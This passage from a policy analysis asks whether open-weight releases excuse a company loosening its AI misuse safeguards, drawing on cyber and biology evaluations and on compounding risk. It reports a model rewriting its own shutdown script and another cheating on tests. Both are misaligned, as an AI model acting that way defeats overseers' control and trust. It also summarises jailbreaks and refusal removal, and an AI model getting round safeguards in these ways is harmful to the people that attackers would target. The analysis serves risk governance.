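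A lead in AI may provide much less protection in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way, and even a quickly designed vaccine needs testing, manufacture and delivery. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

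Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. Some could be ready fairly soon, but new medicines can take many years.

In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. By August of that year, open-weight models had nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology. That is a bad sign for defences that take years to build, although a single test can't show that the buffer has ended.

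Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of capabilities that greatly favour attackers. This is in tension with Toner's opposition to permanent restrictions. A company that waited for adequate defences in biology might have to keep its safeguards so long that the third view would differ little in practice from a fixed minimum.

### If the open release comes first

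The policy then has to deal with a danger that has already spread. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their warning to mean that these capabilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. In response to the spread of open models, Brockman likewise urges companies to give their security teams AI agents and work through their backlogs of known flaws.

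A company can respond to the release without dropping its safeguards for everyone. The release is a good reason to give defenders access sooner, since they now face attackers with a similar tool. The company can approve more defenders while still refusing anonymous users. If its own model is still well ahead of the free one, its safeguards also give defenders more time to prepare for the abilities the free model lacks.

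But once a free model gives attackers the same help, refusing them no longer delays their gaining that ability. Supporters of the third view have to concede this to defenders of relaxation clauses. They still dispute whether the free model's help is really the same, and whether a company should treat a rise in danger as permission to relax its safeguards.

### Where the three views still part

The earlier example of 1,000 attackers a year helps distinguish the positions. Suppose better defences would stop 90% of the attacks that now succeed.

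| Situation | Successes a year, company's model guarded | Successes a year, company's model unguarded | Successes the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open release, weak defences | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Open release, weak defences | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| No open release, strong defences | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Open release, strong defences | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An open release and stronger defences both make the company's safeguards less valuable, but the release increases the total number of successful attacks, while stronger defences reduce it. With strong defences, the company could drop its safeguards and there would still be fewer successful attacks than at the start. After an open release with weak defences, dropping the safeguards would raise the total from five, already higher than at the start, to six.

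A defender of relaxation clauses would reply that the company controls only the last column. If it can justify dropping safeguards that prevent half an attack a year, it may also be able to justify dropping safeguards that prevent one. Supporters of the third view can answer that keeping the safeguards is less of a burden than it looks, because the company would need to keep them only until defenders catch up. That answer works better for software than for biology, and it fails if nobody is strengthening the defences.

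Critics of the clauses would agree that a careless rival should not set the standard, but they would be wary of letting the company's own opinion of society's defences set it instead. They would prefer a minimum that the company cannot justify going below. But Toner's reasoning supports relaxing restrictions once defences are strong, because keeping them would burden legitimate users to delay a capability that society could already withstand.

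## Whether an open model replaces a guarded one

All three views depend partly on how closely an open model can replace a guarded one. The open model must be about as capable at the particular kind of attack, attackers must have the skills to run and use it, and they must actually turn to it when the guarded model refuses. Government evaluations mostly test capability, which is the easiest of these conditions to measure.

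### How many attackers can switch

The example with 1,000 attackers assumed that everyone the company blocked could use the open model instead. Suppose only 40% can, because the rest could use the company's website but lack the money, hardware or skill to run the open model. The 400 who switch succeed 0.5% of the time, which makes two successful attacks a year. The other 600 work without AI and succeed 0.1% of the time, which adds 0.6. The total is 2.6 successful attacks a year, compared with 6 without the safeguards, so the safeguards prevent 3.4 attacks a year. If everyone could switch, they would prevent one.

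| Share of attackers able to use the open model | Successes a year, company's model guarded | Successes a year, company's model unguarded | Successes the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 6 | 4.6 |

If there are *N* attackers and a share *s* of them can switch to the open model, the safeguards prevent *N* × [(*c* − *b*) − *s*(*o* − *b*)] successful attacks. Here *c*, *o* and *b* are the success rates with the company's unguarded model, with the open model and without AI. If *s* is 40%, the safeguards would still prevent three attacks a year even if the open model were as useful as the company's, so equal capability is not enough to make relaxing them harmless.

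Which attackers can switch also matters. People who can run a large model themselves are probably better attackers than average. If the 40% who can switch accounted for 80% of successes whatever tools everyone used, there would be 4.2 successful attacks a year with the safeguards in place, and the safeguards would prevent only 1.8. A company that considered only how many attackers can switch would overestimate what its safeguards achieve.

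### How far behind open models are on cyberattacks

The best evidence on capability comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, based on two types of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

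The longer estimate came from simulated networks, including the one that Mythos Preview was the first model to get through. Attacking that network involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has less confidence in this result because the tests used only a few networks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan rather than when the hacking becomes too hard. In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models have been catching up.

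Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

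Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. If those rates are right and attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90% chance of at least one success, but only two with the best closed model. That may not matter to someone practising on a private copy of the software, but on a live network each failure risks setting off an alarm. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of Kimi K3's success rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

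Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) on their own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against guarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits from the contrast.

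But outsiders have also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a security fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers may therefore not need a guarded model to exploit flaws that defenders have already found.

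Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index of cyber ability, at a level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. This is compatible with Anthropic's comparison if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or against easier targets.

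### Estimates of the general lag

Estimates of the lag across all subjects vary more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists several in *Open-weight models*. It put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The May gap was eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the lag at four to eight months.

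CAISI (2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro matched closed models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and some are not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers to those.

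CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. It was about two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so a company that relied on a general index would have underestimated how well attackers could use it in place of a closed model.

| Evaluator | What the tests covered | Open model | Approximate lag |
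|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Leading open models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
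| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2. The choice of tests also matters, because DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's gave estimates six months apart for the same model. A company that can choose its benchmarks has considerable freedom to make another developer's model look equally capable, or to make its own look safely behind.

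### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI estimates ability with the method examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)). CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

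On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, and success on one did not affect the others, DeepSeek's model would complete it 3% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 71%. These figures show why a modest lead on single tasks can become a large one over a long operation, but they do not describe real cyberattacks, because CAISI's scale covers five subjects.

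Test scores may also overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of the closed models' strengths. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular but violated its instructions in separate tests. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

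Other features of these tests make open models look less capable than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models it tested for capability, but left the refusals trained into every model. It did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with those refusals removed, and CAISI (2026) warns that people who run the model themselves can get around its refusals. A determined attacker could therefore do better with GLM-5.2 than CAISI did, at least on requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

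An open model that lags behind the frontier can also match a company's older models without matching its newest. When GLM-5.2 came out, it closely matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but it earned only 21% of the available points on the Chrome tests, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. Even if GLM-5.2's release had justified looser cyber safeguards on Opus 4.6, it would not have justified them on Mythos Preview.

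### Obtaining and running the open model

Anyone can download open weights, but the most capable models are too large to run on ordinary computers. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. An attacker without such equipment can rent it, or pay a hosting company that already runs the model.

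Price is rarely an obstacle for people who rent. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. The DeepSeek run didn't get as far, but $85 would pay for 71 of them. Renting does bring back some risk of detection, which only people who can run the model on their own machines avoid entirely.

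Smaller models lower this barrier. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models already run on a personal device. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's general performance within a year. If that pattern holds for hacking, a home computer could run models with abilities that first appeared in April 2026 by spring 2027. A larger share of attackers could then switch to an open model even if nobody published a more capable one, and safeguards on the older guarded models would keep losing value.

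### Ease of misuse

Attackers may also consider how much effort it takes to misuse a model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the August version with and without the safeguards that DeepSeek adds to its hosted service. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but, according to Concordia AI, could not revise the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it less capable than the best open and the best closed models in all five risk areas it tested. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own.

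On capability alone, the model gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. DeepSeek's December policy would apparently have placed it in the lowest tier, L1, in every area. But Concordia AI cautions that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use. When its testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's added safeguards improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the model do not get those safeguards.

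An attacker might choose a weaker model that complies over a stronger one they would first have to trick. The better a guarded model's safeguards hold up, the more attackers it would lose to open models. This is partly a success for the safeguards, because those attackers end up with a weaker tool.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

In August 2025, OpenAI faced the question of substitution as a company about to publish weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could train the larger model up to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question concerns marginal risk, which depends on the open models already available and so changes as new ones are released.

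*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this. The researchers trained versions of the model to almost never refuse and to be as capable as possible in the two areas. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not have built such a model from scratch. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

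The worst-case versions mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. On tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available, and released it.

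Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they also relied largely on harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and they assumed that models differed only in their test scores. A model that was easier to run or adapt could add more risk than its scores suggest. Their study was still a more severe test than CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, because they tried to find out what attackers could do with the model after altering it.

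The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Removing refusals and adding web search both raised the biology scores, whereas gpt-oss had not been refusing the cybersecurity tests in the first place. If newer open models respond similarly, tests of the released versions will indicate the cyber danger fairly well but the biological danger poorly.

The conclusions about cybersecurity are now out of date. In 2025, every model in the study failed OpenAI's simulated networks unless it received hints, and Wallace and colleagues described the models they evaluated as meaningfully below High. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step attack, although on a different network, and GLM-5.3 was building working exploits. Closed models advanced too, and OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might reach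 High if progress continued. The August 2025 result therefore supports the decision OpenAI made then, but a company cannot use it to judge what an open model would replace today.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology also requires physical skills that written tests do not measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other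 76 could not use AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

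The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the observed rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their combined analysis suggests that AI raised completion of the core tasks by a factor of 1.32. A new trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 8.7%.

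The trial's more important limit for relaxation clauses is that nobody in it used an open model. Hong and colleagues compared unguarded closed models with no AI, which measures *c* minus *b* in the formula. If that difference was small for novices in mid-2025, safeguards against novices were preventing little harm then, whether or not an open model existed. The trial did not estimate *o*, so it cannot be used to tell whether an open release would remove whatever value the safeguards had.

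Adding a third group that used an open model would test this directly. But the difference between two AI models is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial would have to be even larger. It would also need current models, because Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case as models and tools improve. The results would still apply only to novices. Trained biologists can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so they might gain more from AI, and a weaker model might also be enough for them.

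### Which attackers actually switch

A company can see that it has refused someone, but not what that person does next. Some will find an open model, some will try to trick the guarded one, and others will give up. People who give up count the same in the formula as people who cannot run the open model, so a refusal could remain valuable even when a free equivalent is easy to get. This is most plausible for impulsive or half-committed attackers, and least plausible for states and organised criminals.

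In one well-known case, serious attackers chose a guarded model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, whose operators used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of their work. Open models were available at the time, though CAISI found in November 2025 that the best Chinese one still trailed the leading American models. The spies evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of exposure, whereas Saxe expected attackers to avoid monitored models. But Claude's safeguards did not prevent extensive misuse, so the case is better evidence that closed models are superior than that guarding them is valuable.

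Anthropic could discover this campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service. Spies who used an open model on their own machines would have left no trace with its developer, so they would be much less likely to appear in any public account. Such cases therefore don't show that most attackers prefer closed models. The gap in ability between open and closed models has also narrowed since then, which gives attackers less reason to risk being detected on a closed one.

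### Substitution in each domain

In cybersecurity, open models are now close substitutes for closed models about half a year old. They may be all an attacker needs for some work, such as exploiting flaws that a published fix has revealed. But they are only partial substitutes for the newest closed models, which complete long attacks far more reliably. A company could use this evidence to defend looser cyber safeguards on an older model. Defending them on a model like Astra would be much harder, because an open model could reach OpenAI's High level, which would make section 4.3 relevant, and still be far less useful to an attacker than a model at Critical.

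There is less evidence on biology, and it is mixed. Open models had almost caught up on some written tests by August 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Concordia AI thinks DeepSeek V4 Pro may make some laboratory troubleshooting easier. None of these tests measures how much further a person would get in the laboratory with a guarded model than with an open one, so a company that claimed an open model was a close substitute in biology would be relying on written answers.

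For chemical weapons and harmful manipulation, Concordia AI compared models with one another but did not measure what people could achieve with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed substantial chemistry knowledge, though not the most of the models compared, and its covert manipulation was easier to detect than its predecessor's. These results give a rough ranking of the models but do not provide an estimate of *c*, *o* or *b*.

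Substitution does not apply to a model's own unauthorised actions. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so the true rates may differ.

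## Whether small added risks accumulate

Substitution tests compare one open model with one guarded model at a single moment. But developers keep releasing models, and a company that measures each decision against the latest release may find every time that the decision adds very little risk, even though the total risk can grow a great deal.

### How small steps compound

Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over that from models already available. One developer releases a model that raises the risk by 10%, and that model becomes part of what is available. The next developer's release then raises the risk by 10% from the new level. After *n* such releases, the risk is 1.1^*n* times the original. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which five of 1,000 attackers a year succeed with a free model.

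| Releases so far | Successful attacks a year | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | | |
| 1 | 5.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 13.0 | 10% | 159% |

Each release adds more attacks than the last, with the first adding half an attack a year and the tenth about 1.2. Even if every release added only half an attack, ten would double the total. If four developers each published two such models a year, compounding would more than double the total within a year.

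The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which developers inadvertently release something unacceptably dangerous after a long series of small increases in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also give it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a publisher of open weights. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release.

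OpenAI's relaxation clause could let small added risks accumulate, because it forbids a meaningful rise in overall risk without setting a threshold or a baseline date. The clause limits this somewhat by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. If two companies both had this clause, they couldn't take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the more protective of the two. But if a third developer had no safeguards, both could cite it to justify weakening their own.

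Two releases show how the baseline for judging added risk can change. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models available in August 2025. When Thinking Machines Lab made a similar comparison for Inkling in July 2026, the existing models included gpt-oss and everything published since. Both companies may well have been right that their own models added little risk, but open models had become much better at cyberattacks between the two releases, mostly because of other developers' models.

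### How a DeepSeek model changes level

DeepSeek's three levels also depend on a moving baseline, the strongest open model available at the time, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The table follows two imaginary DeepSeek models awaiting release. Model A scores 60 on a biology benchmark and Model B scores 82, and neither changes.

| Event | Strongest open model | Frontier | Model A (60) | Model B (82) |
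|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 55 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes a model's weights | 62 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| A closed lab releases a better model | 62 | 90 | L1 | L2 |
| Another rival publishes a model's weights | 84 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

At L2, DeepSeek would have to do a red-line analysis of Model A, apply its mitigations strictly and get its ethics committee's approval before publishing the weights. These extra requirements no longer apply once the rival's model scores 62. Model B drops to L2 because a closed lab has made progress.

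Closed models can improve abruptly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed gains in cyber ability that AISI counts among the largest it has observed. If DeepSeek's policy had existed then, a DeepSeek model that matched the cyber frontier in March could have fallen from L3 to L2 in April.

DeepSeek could also move a model down to L1 by waiting. If open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyberattacks, a model that matches the frontier today would drop to L1 in roughly that time, provided another developer publishes a better one. Waiting helps somewhat because it gives defenders time to prepare, but the model would drop to L1 whether or not they used that time.

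DeepSeek can reply that L1 is still a real check. 刘 (2026) reports that L1 models must pass the applicable safety evaluations (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, roughly, "DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, and its strongest models face stricter review before open release"). If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek discloses its AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open release").

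If Model A would enable an attack that crosses one of the red lines, another developer's release does not make that attack acceptable. But without a red-line analysis, DeepSeek might miss the problem unless its ordinary evaluation is good enough to find it.

An L1 release also can't raise the highest score among open models, because a stronger open model is already available. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rules, somebody would have done a red-line analysis before each release that set a new high. But other developers have no such duty, and their releases count towards DeepSeek's baseline even if nobody has examined them.

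According to its policy summary, DeepSeek must record a release's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one whenever it estimates that risk. This should make a long series of small increases easier to notice, but it will limit them only if DeepSeek is willing to stop once the total risk reaches some level.

### What a fixed baseline prevents, and what it costs

A company with a fixed baseline compares every new model with the same past state of the world. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023.

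That date is only an example, as is 2021 in OpenAI's test of whether a harm is "net new", so both companies have some room to choose another date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology leaves less room because its definition specifies the tools of 2021.

If a company measures risk against a fixed baseline, small increases eventually add up to a visible breach of its limit. Suppose it accepts a rise of up to 50% over the starting level and faces ten steps that each raise the current risk by 10%. The first four raise the risk by 46% in total, so it would reject the fifth, which would bring the rise to 61%. A company that compared each step only with the previous one would accept all ten.

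The combined effect of several small increases in risk is easier to detect than any one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attackers' success rate from 0.5% to 0.55%, a trial would need about 328,000 people in each group. Detecting the combined effect of ten such steps, from 0.5% to 1.3%, would take about 2,200 in each group. A company that tests only the latest step will therefore almost never find a statistically significant increase, even when the success rate has risen.

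However, a fixed baseline can require safeguards that no longer protect anyone. Suppose a company's new model and a free model would each let 0.5% of the 1,000 attackers succeed, compared with 0.1% without AI. Measured against a world without either model, the company's model enables four more successful attacks a year, which might well justify safeguards. But if every attacker can use the free model, those safeguards prevent none of the four attacks and still burden legitimate users.

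An old baseline also becomes harder to test against. Researchers can approximate the world of 2021 by giving a control group the internet but no AI, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. To approximate 2023, they would need that year's models, which may no longer be available. A comparison with the past also leaves out any improvement in defences since then, so it can overstate the current danger.

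Even a fixed threshold does not prevent accumulation if the company can relax the safeguards it requires above the threshold, as OpenAI can.

### When another model adds little

The compounding calculation assumes every release makes attackers more successful. Defenders of relaxation clauses can answer that each further release often adds less harm than the last, because attackers already have what they need. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

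In the example, five attackers succeed each year with one free model. A second model, equally useful and easy to run, would leave the total at five, and so would a tenth. It would be a mistake to compare each of the ten models with a world without AI, find that each enables four extra successes, and conclude that there will be 41 successes a year.

Biology tests from August 2025 offer some support for this view. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance. Someone who already had one of these models would probably gain little from another with a similar score. But once models roughly match experts on written questions, such tests may show little about how much practical help the next model would give.

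Saturation is a good argument for releasing a copy of an existing model, but a much weaker one for releasing a model that is 10% more useful than the last, because attackers can do something with it that they could not do before. A company that relies on saturation therefore has to show that its model is close to a copy in the ways that matter to attackers.

### New users, easier use and combined models

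A new model can reach more people without being more capable than existing ones. In the earlier example, an equally capable model that ran on cheaper hardware might raise the share of attackers able to switch from 40% to 70%. Successful attacks would then rise from 2.6 to 3.8 a year, even with the company's safeguards in place. This effect is also limited, because the total stops rising at 5.0, when every attacker can run a free model.

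Modified copies can also bring in new users. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can modify it extensively.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

One professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to run, so the danger from a single release can grow after the developer has assessed it. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take these copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined people can still find the copies elsewhere.

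Attackers may also gain from having several models that make different mistakes. Suppose an attack has five steps, each model has a 50% chance of solving each step, and the attacker can tell whether a solution works. With *n* models that fail independently, the chance of completing the attack is (1 − 0.5^*n*)^5.

| Free models available | Chance of success if they fail independently | Chance if they all fail on the same steps |
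|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | 51% | 3% |
| 4 | 72% | 3% |
| 5 | 85% | 3% |

When the models fail independently, the third adds more than the second, and each later model adds less than the one before. Real models probably fall between the two columns, because they are trained on much of the same data and share some weaknesses. The benefit is also likely to be greater in cybersecurity than in biology, because an attacker can often find out within minutes whether an exploit works, while a failed laboratory step may take days or weeks to detect.

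DeepSeek assigns its levels separately in each area, so they could also miss the added risk from a model that combines abilities. Suppose one open model scores 62 in biology and 40 in cybersecurity, and another scores 40 in biology and 62 in cybersecurity. A DeepSeek model that scored 60 in both would be at L1 in each area, even though no earlier open model had combined the two abilities. The added risk might be small, because people can already switch between the two existing models.

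Some releases weaken protections elsewhere. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that attackers may be able to use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so a new open model could make a closed model less safe. Rising misuse can also exceed what the people who deal with it can handle. Kapoor and colleagues cite the concern that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm law enforcement. If investigators can handle 1,000 cases a month, an increase from 950 to 1,050 does more damage than one from 850 to 950 because it exceeds their capacity.

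Saturation is most plausible when would-be attackers already have an equally good model, or when something other than AI holds them back, such as a lack of materials. Defences can also improve in response to early releases, sometimes with the help of the open models. Kapoor and colleagues think estimates of marginal risk should anticipate this improvement.

Companies have little evidence to tell these situations apart. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the counterfactual risk of open models, compared with closed ones, among the field's uncertainties. A company may be right that its model adds almost no risk, but test scores similar to those of other models are not enough to show it.

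### Limiting the total

A company could use a moving baseline to decide whether a safeguard still helps and a fixed one to limit how far total risk may rise. If it allowed risk to rise no more than 25% above its level on a set date, two successive 10% increases would be allowed, but a third would not, because it would bring the total increase to 33%.

Aviation has a limit of this kind. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers tend to judge each kind of risk separately and often leave unclear how they decide whether the total is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues are discussing different kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but when it is unclear how the total is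 judged, it is also easy to overlook risks that build up over successive releases.

They also describe a rule from established risk management that allows an organisation to add a new risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. An AI company might apply it by loosening one filter only after strengthening another protection against the same harm. This would stop the total risk from rising, as long as the company could measure both changes reasonably well.

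The limit can change over time. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes levels of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context rather than precedent. Tse and colleagues tie the threshold for a release to how well society could withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now could be acceptable later.

No company can enforce a limit on the total risk by itself. If other developers' releases had already raised the risk by 25%, a careful company might have no room left under the limit, even if it had contributed nothing to the rise. A regulator could hold every developer to a common limit. Without a regulator, a company could at least limit its own contribution, for example by promising that all the relaxations of its safeguards since a given date would together add no more than 5% to the risk.

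## Whether another's release excuses one's own

Even if a company could show that loosening a safeguard would add almost nothing to the total risk, it would still be choosing to give some attackers help it had previously refused them. Its excuse would be that they can get the same help elsewhere. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse for decades, mostly with examples about weapons, pollution and voting.

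### Small harms and small chances

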